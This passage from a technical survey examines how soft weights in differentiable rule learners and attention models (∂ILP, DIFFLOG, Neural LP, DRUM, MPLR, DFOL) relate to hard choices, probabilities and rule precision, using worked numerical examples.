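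Incorrect labels can keep the weights soft. Suppose the correct pair derives 20 examples, one of which is mislabeled, and the only alternative derives none. After one inference step, the average error is lowest when the correct pair has a weight of 0.95. The remaining 0.05 is then due to the wrong label and does not mean that the other pair is correct in one case out of 20.

Evans and Grefenstette tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping the labels of the same proportion of positive and negative examples. With 10% of the labels wrong, the mean squared error on test data was at most 0.005 on five of six tasks and 0.065 on the sixth, which was to learn the relation "son".

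They also tracked entropy as the proportion of wrong labels increased. In some cases, it fell again as the proportion approached 100%. If every label in the even-number task is wrong, the examples describe the odd numbers perfectly, so the system learns a rule for odd numbers. Entropy is then zero because the weights are one-hot, even though they select the wrong definition.

### DIFFLOG: rules that are partly present

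Si, Raghothaman and colleagues (2019) present DIFFLOG in *Synthesizing Datalog Programs Using Numerical Relaxation*. The system selects rules from a list of candidates to form a program in Datalog, a logic programming language. Each rule has an independent weight between 0 and 1, which they suggest picturing as the extent to which the rule is present in the current program. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so several rules can be fully present together, and a weight of 0.5 on one rule doesn't mean that another rule has the other 0.5.

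To score a conclusion, DIFFLOG multiplies the weights of the rules used in each derivation, counting a rule each time it appears, and takes the highest product. Suppose that under one rule, with weight 0.8, two people belong to the same generation if they have a child in common. Under a second rule, with weight 0.6, they belong to the same generation if each has a child and those children belong to the same generation. In Si and colleagues' example, one derivation that Will and Ann belong to the same generation uses only the first rule and scores 0.8. Another uses both rules and scores 0.48, so the conclusion gets 0.8.

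Adding the two scores, as Neural LP does with its paths, would give 1.28. Si and colleagues avoid sums partly because a rule that refers to itself can produce infinitely many derivations, so the total could grow without limit.

Training adjusts the weights until desired conclusions score close to 1 and undesired ones close to 0, but it doesn't bring small weights all the way to zero. A conclusion scores above zero whenever rules with weights above zero can derive it, so a program that kept all of those rules could still derive undesired conclusions.

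After each round of training, DIFFLOG finds the highest-scoring derivation of every labelled conclusion. It collects the rules that appear in the derivations of desired conclusions and, separately, those in the derivations of undesired ones. If the two collections share no rules, it runs the first as an ordinary Datalog program and returns it if it fits all the examples. Because DIFFLOG doesn't select rules by a threshold on their weights, a rule with a weight of 0.55 can end up fully in the program while one with 0.7 is left out.

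This often happens long before the weights settle. Si and colleagues ran 32 searches in parallel on each problem and reported the first to succeed. On eight of the 20 problems in one table, the successful search needed only one iteration. One of these eight required a program of ten rules, chosen from 129 candidates. The final weights matter little in such cases, because the search stops as soon as they lead to a program that passes the check.

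DIFFLOG follows the slope of the error and occasionally makes random changes to the weights, which help it escape local minima. In 320 runs on ten problems, this combined method ran out of time 4 times, compared with 125 times for the version without random changes and 217 times for the version with only random changes.

### Pushing the weights towards a choice

Designers who want a hard choice can impose one rather than wait for the weights to concentrate on their own. Suppose two options have scores of 2 and 1 and lead to outputs of 10 and 20, and the correct output is 20. The second option is right even though its score is lower.

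The simplest way to concentrate the weights is to lower the temperature τ in the softmax:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ).

At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.731 and 0.269. At 0.1, they are 0.99995 and 0.00005. The scores are the same in both cases, so the higher first weight at 0.1 doesn't mean that the model has learned more about the first option.

A low temperature also makes it harder to correct a mistake. The slope of the second weight with respect to its own score is a₁a₂/τ, which is 0.197 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.00045 at 0.1, so the signal that would raise the second score is more than 400 times weaker at the lower temperature. Designers therefore often start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

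An entropy penalty leaves the softmax alone and adds a term to the error:

new error = old error + λH, where H = −Σⱼ aⱼ ln aⱼ.

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With two options, H is 0.69 for an even split, 0.58 for weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and 0 for a one-hot set. The penalty favours whichever option has the larger weight, whether or not it is correct. In the example, it would push the first option's weight up while the original error pushes it down. If the penalty is too strong early in training, the model can settle on an option that had the larger weight only by chance.

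Sparsemax replaces the exponential with subtraction:

aⱼ = max(sⱼ − t, 0),

where the threshold t has whatever value makes the weights add up to 1. For scores of 2 and 1, t is 1 and the weights are exactly 1 and 0. For scores of 2 and 1.5, t is 1.25 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Once an option's score is below the threshold, a small increase has no effect on its weight, so the slope is zero, just as with hardmax.

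Gumbel-softmax adds random noise so that the model tries different options during training. For each option, it draws a random number uⱼ between 0 and 1, calculates gⱼ = −ln(−ln uⱼ), and adds the result to the score:

aⱼ = exp((sⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) / Σᵢ exp((sᵢ + gᵢ)/τ).

The noise formula ensures that each option has the highest noisy score with exactly its ordinary softmax probability, here 0.731 for the first option and 0.269 for the second. If the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.8, the noisy scores are about 1.81 and 2.50, so the second option wins this draw. At a temperature of 0.1, its weight is 0.999. It would be a mistake to read that weight as a confidence, because the first option wins about 73% of draws.

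The straight-through estimator uses hardmax to calculate the output and softmax to calculate the slope. A common way to write it is

a = hardmax(s) + softmax(s) − c,

where c is the current value of softmax(s), which the slope calculation treats as a constant. The last two terms cancel, so the model uses weights of 1 and 0 and its output is 10. The true slope of the output with respect to the second score is zero, but the method uses the softmax slope of 1.97. Training therefore raises the second score until it overtakes the first, and the output jumps to 20. The model already makes hard choices during training, so it needs no rounding afterwards. But the slope belongs to a different function from the one the model is computing, and following it doesn't always reduce the error.

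REINFORCE does without a soft mixture altogether. The model samples one option, observes a reward R and adjusts the scores according to

slope of the expected reward = average of R × (slope of ln p),

where p is the probability of the sampled option. Suppose the reward is 1 for the second option and 0 for the first. The model samples the second option 26.9% of the time, and each time the formula gives its score a push of 1 − 0.269, or 0.731. The average push is 0.197. When the model samples the first option, it learns nothing.

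This becomes a serious problem when rewards are rare. With 15 operations, a table of five columns and four steps, Neural Programmer can make up to 75⁴, or about 32 million, combinations of choices. If 1,000 of them gave the right answer, a model that sampled evenly would earn a reward about once in 32,000 attempts. Neelakantan and colleagues suspect this is why their hard-choice version failed. Dynamic neural module networks avoid the problem by searching only a few layouts for each question. Neelakantan and colleagues also mention a system very similar to theirs, the neural symbolic machine, that was trained with REINFORCE but had only two operations and three steps.

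## When a soft mixture equals an average over hard choices

A model trained with REINFORCE draws one option at a time, and its results can be averaged over many draws. A soft model computes a single result from the weighted average of the options. If the two values agree, reading the weights as confidences is well justified, because the soft output is exactly the average result of choosing with the weights as probabilities. If they disagree, the weights may still add up to 1, but the model doesn't use them as the probabilities of a choice when it computes its output.

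### The linearity condition

Suppose a model draws option j with probability aⱼ. Let eⱼ be the one-hot set of weights that selects option j, and let F be everything the model calculates from the weights. The average result over many draws is

a₁F(e₁) + … + aₙF(eₙ).

The soft model computes F(a), where a is the full set of weights. F(a) equals the average over hard choices for every a only if F is linear in the weights.

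A soft mixture and an average over hard choices can differ if the model squares the value it receives. Suppose two options have the values 0 and 2 and a weight of 0.5 each. The soft model squares the average value, 1, and gets 1. A model that draws one option according to the weights gets 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. The gap shrinks as the weights approach one-hot. With a weight of 0.01 on the value 0 and 0.99 on the value 2, the soft result is 3.92 and the average over draws is 3.96. If one weight is exactly 1, the two results are equal for any function the model applies.

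Many models have several sets of weights, one for each step. If the draws at different steps are independent, the average of a product is the product of the averages. A rule that needs option j at one step and option k at the next is then selected with probability aⱼbₖ, where b is the second step's set of weights, and the soft model gives it the same coefficient. So the two calculations still agree if F is linear in each set, which means that no product contains the same set twice.

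Using the same set of weights twice causes two errors. In a one-hot set z, each entry is 0 or 1, so zⱼ × zⱼ equals zⱼ, and its average is aⱼ. The soft model computes aⱼ², which is smaller. For two different options, zⱼ × zₖ is always 0, because a single draw can't select both, but the soft model computes aⱼaₖ. The soft model thus underestimates results that need the same option twice and gives nonzero values to results that no single choice could produce.

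### Neural LP's scores as expected counts

Neural LP meets the condition as long as it does not rescale its memory. Each set of weights applies at only one step, and each step reads only the results of earlier steps. A path traced back from the final scores therefore always moves to earlier steps and passes through each set at most once. The recurrent network that produces the weights is nonlinear, but the equality still holds because the weights do not depend on which relation a draw would have selected at any step.

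One could therefore sample a relation and an earlier result for each step, run the single resulting rule, and count the paths by which it leads to each candidate. A candidate's soft score is exactly the average of its count. Yang and colleagues accurately describe this calculation when they write that Neural LP "learns a distribution over logical rules".

The score is an expected number of paths, so it can be higher than the probability that the drawn rule reaches the candidate. In the earlier example with P and Q, one candidate scores 0.72 because a rule with a 24% chance of being drawn reaches it by three paths.

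Training raises the logarithm of this average. The average of the logarithms would be unusable, because any rule with no path to the correct answer would contribute the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity.

Yang and colleagues optionally rescale each memory vector to length 1, which breaks the condition because the vector's original length depends on the weights and on the graph around the given entity. The earlier weights were 0.8 for P and 0.2 for Q at the first step, and 0.7 and 0.3 at the second. If the final average gives 0.25 to the first result and 0.75 to the second, the rule PP has a confidence of 0.42 in the recovered list and P alone has 0.20, a ratio of 2.1.

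Consider two given entities, A and B. P leads to one entity from A and to nine from B. From both A and B, Q leads to one further entity, and each of the four two-step rules leads to one entity of its own. The first memory vector has length 0.82 for A and 2.41 for B, while the second has length 0.63 for both. After rescaling, PP has a coefficient of 0.67 for both, but P has a coefficient of 0.24 for A and 0.08 for B. The ratio of PP's coefficient to P's is 2.8 for A and 8.1 for B, so no single list of confidences can describe the model.

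The rescaled output isn't an average over draws either. If the model drew P for the entity with nine neighbours, each neighbour would get one third after rescaling. Each neighbour's average over all draws would then be 0.27, but the soft model gives it 0.33. Rescaling leaves the ranking unchanged only if every average in the model takes a single earlier result, because rescaling then multiplies all the final scores by the same number.

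### Repeated choices in ∂ILP

∂ILP uses the same weights at every inference step, so any conclusion that takes more than one step can violate the condition. A simplified calculation with two single clauses, instead of ∂ILP's pairs of clauses, shows how. Clause A makes a place reachable if a road leads there from a reachable place, and clause B does the same for ferries. The program must consist of one clause or the other. Each clause has a weight of 0.5, and the starting point has a value of 1.

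After two inference steps, a town two roads away has a value of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If the system drew one program and kept it, the value would average 0.5, because the system would draw A half the time, and A reaches the town. An island one road and then one ferry away also gets 0.25, although neither program reaches it. For these two steps, the soft model behaves like a system that draws a new clause at each step.

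With more steps, the values move further from an average over hard choices. Evans and Grefenstette combine a fact's old value x with its newly derived value y as x + y − xy. This is the probability that at least one of two independent events happens, but deriving a fact again by the same clause is not independent evidence for it.

| Inference steps | Town one road away | Town two roads away | Island by road, then ferry |
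|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Average over single programs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Evans and Grefenstette interpret the values as probabilities rather than degrees of truth, but in this example the values are not the probabilities that a randomly drawn program derives each fact. They first tried keeping the larger of the old and new values, which would have held the nearer town at 0.5 and the other two places at 0.25, but gradient descent worked less well that way.

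The discrepancy nearly disappears once one weight is close to 1. With a weight of 0.99 on clause A, the town two roads away has a value of 0.98 after two steps, and the island has a value of 0.01. The discrepancy matters more while the weights are still mixed. If the island were a positive example, its value after two steps would be highest at an even split, so training on that example would favor an even split over choosing one clause. In the real system, a single pair could contain both clauses, but different pairs mix across steps in the same way.

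### Hidden choices in captioning and translation

Networks that caption images or translate sentences predict the next word with a nonlinear function of the weighted average. The captioning network in *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) represents an image by 196 vectors, one for each cell of a 14-by-14 grid, and computes softmax weights over the cells before each word. According to the paper, a weight can be either the probability that a cell is the right place to focus or the cell's relative importance in a blend. Xu and colleagues built a hard version that samples one cell and a soft version that takes the weighted average of all the vectors.

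Xu and colleagues argue that soft attention approximately averages over the hard choices. If the word scores were linear in the image vector, applying softmax to the averaged scores would give a normalized geometric mean of the predictions from the individual cells. They rely on an earlier result that this mean is close to the ordinary average. How close the two are depends on how much the cells disagree. Suppose there are only two possible words, and two equally weighted cells give the correct word probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.75, while the normalized geometric mean is 0.91.

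The hard version did slightly better on BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human captions. It scored 21.3, 19.9 and 25.0 on three image collections, against 19.5, 19.1 and 24.3 for the soft version. On METEOR, another measure, the soft version scored higher on the largest collection, 23.9 to 23.0. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because the hard version trained on the weighted average instead of a sample for a random half of the images, and the soft version had an extra penalty that encouraged it to cover the whole image.

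*Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2018) makes a cleaner comparison, mainly on German-to-English translation. It treats the source word behind each translated word as a true hidden choice. Its exact method makes a separate prediction from each source word and averages the predictions, whereas soft attention averages the source vectors and makes one prediction.

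Soft attention and an average over hard choices can lead to different translations. Suppose two source words have equal weight. From one, the scores of three possible English words are 4, 0 and 3; from the other, they are 0, 4 and 3. An average over hard choices averages the two predictions, which gives probabilities of 0.37, 0.37 and 0.27. Soft attention averages the scores to 2, 2 and 3, which gives 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The third word becomes the most probable, although it is not the most probable from either source word alone. Deng and colleagues prove that the gap between the two methods' probabilities is at most the maximum curvature of the prediction function, so the gap is zero when the function is linear.

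The models compared here have the same architecture and number of parameters but were trained in different ways. The table gives perplexity (lower when the model assigns more probability to the correct words), BLEU (higher is better) and the average entropy of the attention weights.

| Training method | Perplexity | BLEU | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 7.17 | 32.77 | 1.24 |
| Exact average of predictions | 6.34 | 33.29 | 0.82 |
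| Hard attention | 7.37 | 31.40 | 0.05 |
| Variational attention | 6.08 | 33.68 | 0.54 |

Treating the alignment as a hidden choice improved the predictions and made the weights more concentrated. The exact method also scored 60.3 at answering questions about images, against 58.9 for soft attention.

Hard attention did worst in the table, even though Deng and colleagues went through every source word instead of sampling. Its training objective is the average of the logarithms of the predictions, which is a lower bound on the logarithm of their average. Spreading the weights does not improve this objective when the right source word is uncertain. Suppose two source words are each correct half the time, and the target word has a probability of 0.8 from the correct one and 0.01 from the other. Over two cases, one in which each source word is correct, the logarithm of the average totals −1.81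 with an even split and −4.83 with all the weight on one word. The average of the logarithms totals −4.83 for any split.

Variational attention raises the bound by using a second network during training. This network receives the correct translation and produces a better alignment, from which the main model learns. The main model's weights are therefore alignment probabilities computed without the next word, while the second network's take that word into account. On the image questions, variational attention assigned more probability to the correct answers than soft attention did, but its score was lower, at 58.4.

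Deng and colleagues also tested models with a different method from the one used in training. A model trained with soft attention performed only slightly worse when they averaged the predictions from its five highest-weighted source words. They take this as a possible sign that soft attention approximates a model with a hidden choice. However, models trained with hidden choices performed badly with soft attention at test time. The rest of the network adapts to the kind of input it receives in training, even though the weights may look alike in both kinds of model.

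The exact method makes one prediction per source word, which is feasible for a single attention step. But Deng and colleagues note that the best translation models of the time made the equivalent of 150 attention queries for every translated word. With 20 source words, an exact average would have to cover 20¹⁵⁰ combinations.

### Attention as a posterior probability

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 interpret a transformer's attention weights as posterior probabilities, meaning probabilities that take some piece of evidence into account. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, works out the assumptions this requires. One position in the text is the hidden source of the information needed, and the query is a noisy copy of that position's key, with normally distributed noise of variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of each source is then a softmax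 over the scores

q·kⱼ/σ² − |kⱼ|²/(2σ²) + ln πⱼ,

where q is the query, kⱼ is the key of source j and πⱼ is the source's prior probability, before the query is known. Standard attention uses only the first term, with σ² equal to the square root of the number of entries in each vector. The formulas agree if all keys have the same length and all sources the same prior, or if the prior rises with the length of the key just enough to cancel the middle term. For vectors with 64 entries, σ² is 8, so a key with a squared length of 64 would need a prior 7.4 times as high as a key with a squared length of 32.

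A suitable prior exists for any set of keys, so any softmax attention weights can be described as posterior probabilities. The description is therefore weak evidence about what a trained model has learned. Other papers assign the terms differently. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) treats positional information as the prior. *Beyond Static Positional Encoding* (2026) treats the query-key dot product as the prior and position as the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the two factors, so the weights are the same whichever one is called the prior.

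The attention step itself meets the linearity condition because its output is a weighted sum of vectors called values, one for each position. This sum equals the average value fetched by drawing positions at random according to their weights. Chedid calls it a posterior mean, assuming also that each value is the average of what its source would supply. But the layers that follow are not linear, and the average can lose information they need. For example, equally weighted values of 0 and 2 have the same average as a single value of 1, so no later layer could compute the expected square from that output alone, since it is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. For accurate prediction, Chedid therefore also requires that the output preserve the relevant information and that the rest of the network use it correctly.

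Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, study a task in which the whole model meets the condition. The model has a single attention step and no nonlinear layers after it. Each input is a sequence of random vectors, and the correct output is a linear function of one of them, plus optional noise. The position of that vector is hidden, but its match with a fixed direction gives a clue. They prove that with the right parameters, softmax attention reaches the lowest possible average squared error, and its weights are then the true posterior probabilities of the hidden position. Attention that replaces softmax with a linear function can't reach this error. When the model has to learn from limited data, softmax attention is no longer optimal, but it still does better than the linear version.

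A model can also output correct probabilities even if none of its attention weights are correct probabilities. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal et al., 2025) reports that small transformers match exact posteriors to within about a thousandth of a bit on tasks they could not have memorized. That result concerns the final output, which depends on all the layers together.

*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) rejects the posterior reading of the weights. It describes the softmax in attention as "a differentiable argmax" that looks up one position, and places the Bayesian calculation in the feed-forward layer that follows. In its construction, this layer combines two probabilities m and n into mn / (mn + (1 − m)(1 − n)), which is not linear in m. If attention gave equal weight to two positions holding 0.9 and 0.1, the layer would receive 0.5, and combining that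 with 0.9 gives 0.9. Combining each position's value with 0.9 separately and averaging the results gives 0.74. The construction therefore needs attention weights close to one-hot, as the relaxation reading assumes.

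## What a rule's learned confidence measures

As long as Neural LP does not rescale its memory, a rule's confidence is the probability that the model would draw that rule if it sampled one option at each step. Researchers also use "confidence" and "probability" for other properties of rules, so this probability is easy to mistake for another. Wei, Li and colleagues (2021) built MPLR, a successor to Neural LP that gives each rule a confidence between 0 and 1. They call this confidence a probability but do not specify of which event. Ławrynowicz and colleagues' chapter on rule mining uses "confidence" for the share of a rule's conclusions that are correct, as counted in the data.

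### Six numbers for one rule

Take a rule that predicts which languages people speak from their country of birth:

speaks(X, Y) ← born_in(X, Z) ∧ official_language(Z, Y)

Suppose a rule's conditions match ten pairs of a person and a language, and the graph contains the predicted fact for six of them. The rule's precision is then 0.6, which Ławrynowicz and colleagues call the standard confidence. It counts each pair once, however many paths connect the person to the language.

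The standard confidence treats every missing fact as false, although knowledge graphs are usually incomplete. Ławrynowicz and colleagues describe an alternative that counts a conclusion as wrong only if the graph lists another language for that person. If the graph lists no language for two of the four people in the unconfirmed pairs, the confidence is 6/8, or 0.75. On YAGO2, a large graph of general facts, this version was better at ranking the rules that predicted new true facts. It suits nationality better than languages, because a graph that lists one of a person's languages often omits others.

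Neural LP learns each rule's share in a mixture, and that share depends on the other rules. Suppose the graph contains 18 facts about which languages people speak. The birth rule leads to six of them, and a rule that uses the country of residence leads to the other 12, with one path to each fact. Training then favors a share of 1/3 for the birth rule and 2/3 for the residence rule. If the birth rule were the only one in the model, its share would be 1, but its precision would still be 0.6.

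The probability that a rule is the correct one is another, separate quantity, and ∂ILP's weights express this kind of belief. In an example that uses only the ten pairs, exactly one of two rules is correct and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. The birth rule contradicts four labels and its rival contradicts three. The extra contradiction makes the observed labels nine times less likely under the birth rule. If both rules were equally plausible beforehand, the birth rule's probability is now 0.1.

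In stochastic logic programs, which Muggleton introduced in 1996, the number on a rule is the probability of choosing it at a step in a proof. If each of the 18 facts has a single derivation and no derivation fails, the best estimate of the birth rule's probability is 6/18. This equals the rule's share in the mixture, which fits Yang and colleagues' comparison of their weighted rules with these programs.

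ProbLog, a language that De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen introduced in 2007, attaches to each rule the probability that it is present in the program. If the birth rule has a probability of 0.6, it supports all ten conclusions with probability 0.6 and none otherwise, so it supports six on average but never exactly six in a single program. Later versions of ProbLog draw separately for each instance of a rule, which is closer to precision. The probabilities of different rules don't have to add up to 1. An answer that follows from either of two rules, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8, has a probability of 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92.

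Richardson and Domingos (2006) let the weight of a rule in a Markov logic network be any real number w. Each additional instance of the rule that holds multiplies the relative probability of a possible world by exp(w). The weight is therefore not a probability, although Wei and colleagues write that these networks equip rules with probability. If nothing else affects the ten conclusions, a weight of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, gives each of them a probability of 0.6. A rule with a precision of 0.9 would need a weight of about 2.2, and one with a precision below 0.5 would need a negative weight.

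### Why a mixture share can ignore wrong conclusions

The shares of 1/3 and 2/3 come from Neural LP's training objective, the sum of the logarithms of the correct answers' scores. If a is the birth rule's share, the objective is

6 ln a + 12 ln(1 − a),

which is highest at a = 6/18. The formula contains only the facts that each rule gets right. If the residence rule matches 15 pairs, its precision is 12/15, or 0.8. If it matches 120 pairs, its precision is 0.1, and the shares are exactly the same. The residence rule would then have twice the birth rule's confidence and one sixth of its precision.

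So without rescaling, a high confidence in Neural LP mainly shows that a rule accounts for many of the training facts. If the model rescales its memory vectors to length 1, wrong conclusions also affect the confidence, because a rule that leads to many entities then adds less to the score of each. MPLR's error measure penalizes a high score for any entity that is not a listed answer, so its weights are more likely to follow precision than Neural LP's are.

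### When the data do not fix the shares

Even a perfectly trained model may have no unique set of confidences. Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019), in *DRUM*, start from a score that multiplies each rule's confidence by the number of paths it provides and adds up the products. Suppose two rules connect exactly the same pairs by the same number of paths. For a pair with three paths under each rule, confidences of 0.5 and 0 contribute

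0.5 × 3 + 0 × 3 = 1.5,

and confidences of 0.25 and 0.25 contribute

0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5.

The same holds for every other pair, so the two versions of the model give identical answers to every question. The training data determine the two rules' total confidence, 0.5, but not each rule's share of it.

This can easily happen in Neural LP, because the model adds the inverse of each relation to the graph. If the graph records every marriage both as wife(Ada, Ben) and as husband(Ben, Ada), the inverse of "husband" has the same matrix as "wife". The model can then express "the wife of a child's father is the child's mother" in two ways and divide the weight between them in any proportion. Both versions have the same precision, even if one gets a weight of 0.5 and the other almost nothing, so a low weight doesn't necessarily mean that a rule is bad.

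The random starting weights can decide the split. Under plain gradient descent on the scores, the slope for each score is proportional to that option's current weight, so when both weights are growing, the option that starts slightly ahead gets larger updates. Training the model several times would reveal the problem if the split changed while the total stayed the same. The problem is milder for rules that overlap on most pairs but not all, because the data then favor one split, though only slightly.

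### MPLR and saturation

Wei and colleagues proposed a measure called saturation to check the quality of learned rules. Macro saturation is the share of a relation's known facts that a rule can reach. Ławrynowicz and colleagues call the same calculation head coverage. Micro saturation is the rule's share of the paths, up to a maximum length, that connect the two entities in a fact, averaged over the relation's facts. Comprehensive saturation is the product of macro and micro saturation.

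For example, under one rule, X is Y's wife if X is the mother of Y's son. In the Family dataset, which has 28,356 facts about 3,007 people, this rule reaches 47% of the known "wife" facts. On average, 35% of the paths between wife and husband follow it. The rule's comprehensive saturation is 0.17.

Neither part of the saturation measure counts wrong conclusions. The rule that a brother's brother is a brother has a macro saturation of 0.86, even though it implies that Ben is his own brother if Ben and Dan are brothers.

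Micro saturation is closely related to the shares that Neural LP's objective favors. Expectation–maximization, a standard method for fitting a mixture, starts with provisional shares and divides the credit for each fact among the rules that lead to it, in proportion to each rule's share multiplied by its number of paths. Each rule's average credit then becomes its new share. If all rules start with equal shares, the first update makes each rule's share equal to its micro saturation, provided that every fact has at least one path and every rule has its own free weight. Saturation and learned confidence are therefore likely to agree to some extent, but that agreement would not show that either tracks precision.

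Wei and colleagues report "great agreement" between MPLR's top rules and the rules with high saturation. They compare the two lists by eye and give no correlation. For "wife", the same two rules lead both lists, in opposite order. For "uncle", the lists differ much more:

| Position in MPLR's list | X is Y's uncle if X is… | Comprehensive saturation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the brother of Y's father | 0.06 |
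| 2 | the uncle of Y's brother | 0.18 |
| 3 | the brother of Y's mother | 0.02 |
| 4 | the mother of Y's brother | not listed |
| 5 | the sister of Y's brother | not listed |
| 6 | the uncle of Y's sister | 0.13 |
| not in the top six | the brother of Y's uncle | 0.20 |
| not in the top six | the brother of Y's aunt | 0.17 |

The learned order is better than saturation at the top. A father's brother is always an uncle, whereas an uncle's brother may be the child's father. MPLR puts the reliable rule first, and the rule with the highest saturation does not make its top six. Yet the fourth and fifth rules are absurd, since no mother or sister is an uncle, and both rank above a correct rule. (A bad rule can inherit weight from a condition it shares with a good one.)

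A model can make such errors and still predict well. MPLR ranked the correct answer first for 54% of the test questions on Family, compared with 34% for Neural LP, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it still learns logically incorrect rules. They also note that an entity can rank high because many low-scored rules lead to it, so a model that ranks answers well may still be unsuitable for rule mining.

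### Counting precision after training

A more direct check is to extract rules from the weights and then count how often each rule is right. *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) does this with a system called DFOL. Each row of DFOL's weight matrix represents one rule and contains a weight for every condition the rule could include. Training pushes the weights in a row to add up to 1, so a rule with two conditions may have a weight of 0.5 on each, which does not indicate doubt about either.

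To extract rules, Gao and colleagues apply thresholds from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05, to every row. For a row with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.05 gives a rule with three conditions, 0.3 gives two conditions, and 0.45 gives one. They then compute the precision of each candidate rule and discard those below a minimum. The minimum is 1 for small tasks with complete data, such as the grandparent task, and 0.3 for larger graphs, where many true facts are missing.

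The rules DFOL learned are published with counts of how often each one holds. In a collection of facts about nations, DFOL learned three rules for a relation named "blockpositionindex". One reverses the direction of the same relation and holds in 48 of 52 cases. Another uses a relation about emigrants and holds in 15 of 25, a precision of 0.6. The third holds in only 7 of 22, just above the minimum. The counts also show that some of the rules for another relation have a precision of 1.0 based on a single case, which is weak evidence.

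Standard confidence counts each pair once, but Gao and colleagues' precision counts every way of filling in a rule's variables, including those in the middle of a chain. One of their rules has 336 matches, although the 14 nations in the collection form only 196 ordered pairs. If a rule reaches one correct pair by three paths and one wrong pair by one path, its precision is 1/2 when counted by pairs and 3/4 when counted Gao and colleagues' way.

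Rules that pass the filter can also lead to many wrong conclusions. On a dataset about countries, DFOL learned the rule that a country lies in the same region as its neighbor, which held in 723 of 1,067 cases (68%) in the training facts. Gao and colleagues still report an accuracy of 100% on two of the three versions of this task, because they define accuracy as the share of true test facts that the rules derive. They do not report whether candidate rules with higher weights had higher precision, and their method doesn't depend on this because it uses the counts to choose which rules to keep.

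### Human ratings of rules

A rule can also be precise without being a good explanation. *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that correctly predicted that the actor Chuck Connors died of natural causes. Its reasoning path relied on places of birth and death. Many people were born and died in Los Angeles, and natural causes are the most common manner of death, so such a path often leads to the right answer. But the city where someone was born or died does not explain how they died.

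To measure how common this is, Lv and colleagues built a dataset of 176,524 facts from Wikidata. For each test fact, they found every path of up to three steps between the two entities, about 16 million paths in all. Replacing the entities with variables reduced these to 96,019 rules. They used AnyBURL to compute each rule's confidence from counts in the data, and selected the 15,458 rules with a confidence of at least 0.01. Annotators judged up to ten actual paths for each of these rules as reasonable (1), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). Ten people rated each path, and the average became the rule's score.

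Counted confidence separated good rules from bad ones only roughly. The rules above the threshold averaged a rating of 0.216 in a sample of 500, and those below it averaged 0.005. But a sample of rules that AnyBURL had not found averaged 0.069, higher than its low-confidence rules.

Lv and colleagues used these ratings to evaluate nine reasoning systems, including Neural LP. For each test fact, they checked whether a system's rules gave a path to the correct answer and looked up the rating of its best path. The table shows the results for three of the systems, along with the highest ratings possible from always picking the best available path. All values are multiplied by 100.

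| | Test facts with a path | Average rating of the path | Product of the two | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural LP | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 | 30.6 |
| AMIE+ | 77.0 | 42.1 | 32.4 | 48.7 |
| AnyBURL | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 | 70.4 |
| Best available path | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 | – |

Neural LP's paths have by far the highest average rating, but they cover only a tenth of the test facts. Lv and colleagues explain that Neural LP uses only high-confidence rules as explanations. This is some evidence that its top-ranked rules make sense to people, but each method's ratings are averaged over different facts, and the tenth that Neural LP covers may be the easiest to explain.

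Neural LP also ranked the correct answer in the top ten for 30.6% of the questions, three times as often as it provided a path. This may be because many of its correct answers depended on rules with too little weight to appear in the list.

The benchmark does not compare Neural LP's confidences with the human ratings rule by rule, but Lv and colleagues made a similar comparison for counted confidence. They scored each model's paths using human ratings of rules, then using ratings based on the confidences from four rule-mining systems, and compared both sets of scores with direct human judgments of the paths. The scores based on human ratings differed from the direct judgments by 1.8 points on average, those based on AnyBURL's confidences by 11.8, and those based on the other three systems by 16.7 to 18.5. Counted confidence is thus a poor substitute for human judgment of whether a rule explains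 anything, so a learned confidence could track precision perfectly and still match human judgment poorly.

### The case for a learned score

Sadeghian and colleagues argue that a system that has to predict missing facts should learn whatever rule scores lead to the best predictions, rather than use each rule's precision as its score. They call support and confidence "fixed heuristic measures" and argue that these are not the best choice for every use of a rule.

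This could help when rules overlap. Suppose two rules always give the same answers, each with a precision of 0.6, and a third rule has a precision of 0.8. The first two rules give one candidate answer, and the third gives another. Adding the precisions gives the first candidate 1.2 and the second 0.8, although the second is more likely to be correct. Scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8 would rank the candidates correctly. A score of 0.3 understates the precision of each overlapping rule, but it is useful for prediction.

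Training doesn't guarantee such scores. Like Neural LP, DRUM learns only from true facts, so its objective doesn't directly compare correct conclusions with wrong ones. Scoring each answer by its most confident rule, instead of adding up several, also avoids the double counting. AnyBURL did this in Lv and colleagues' tests. In the example, the two candidates would get 0.6 and 0.8, the right order, without any learned weights. AnyBURL's Hits@10 was more than twice Neural LP's, but the two systems also used different rules, so the scoring method may not be the main cause.

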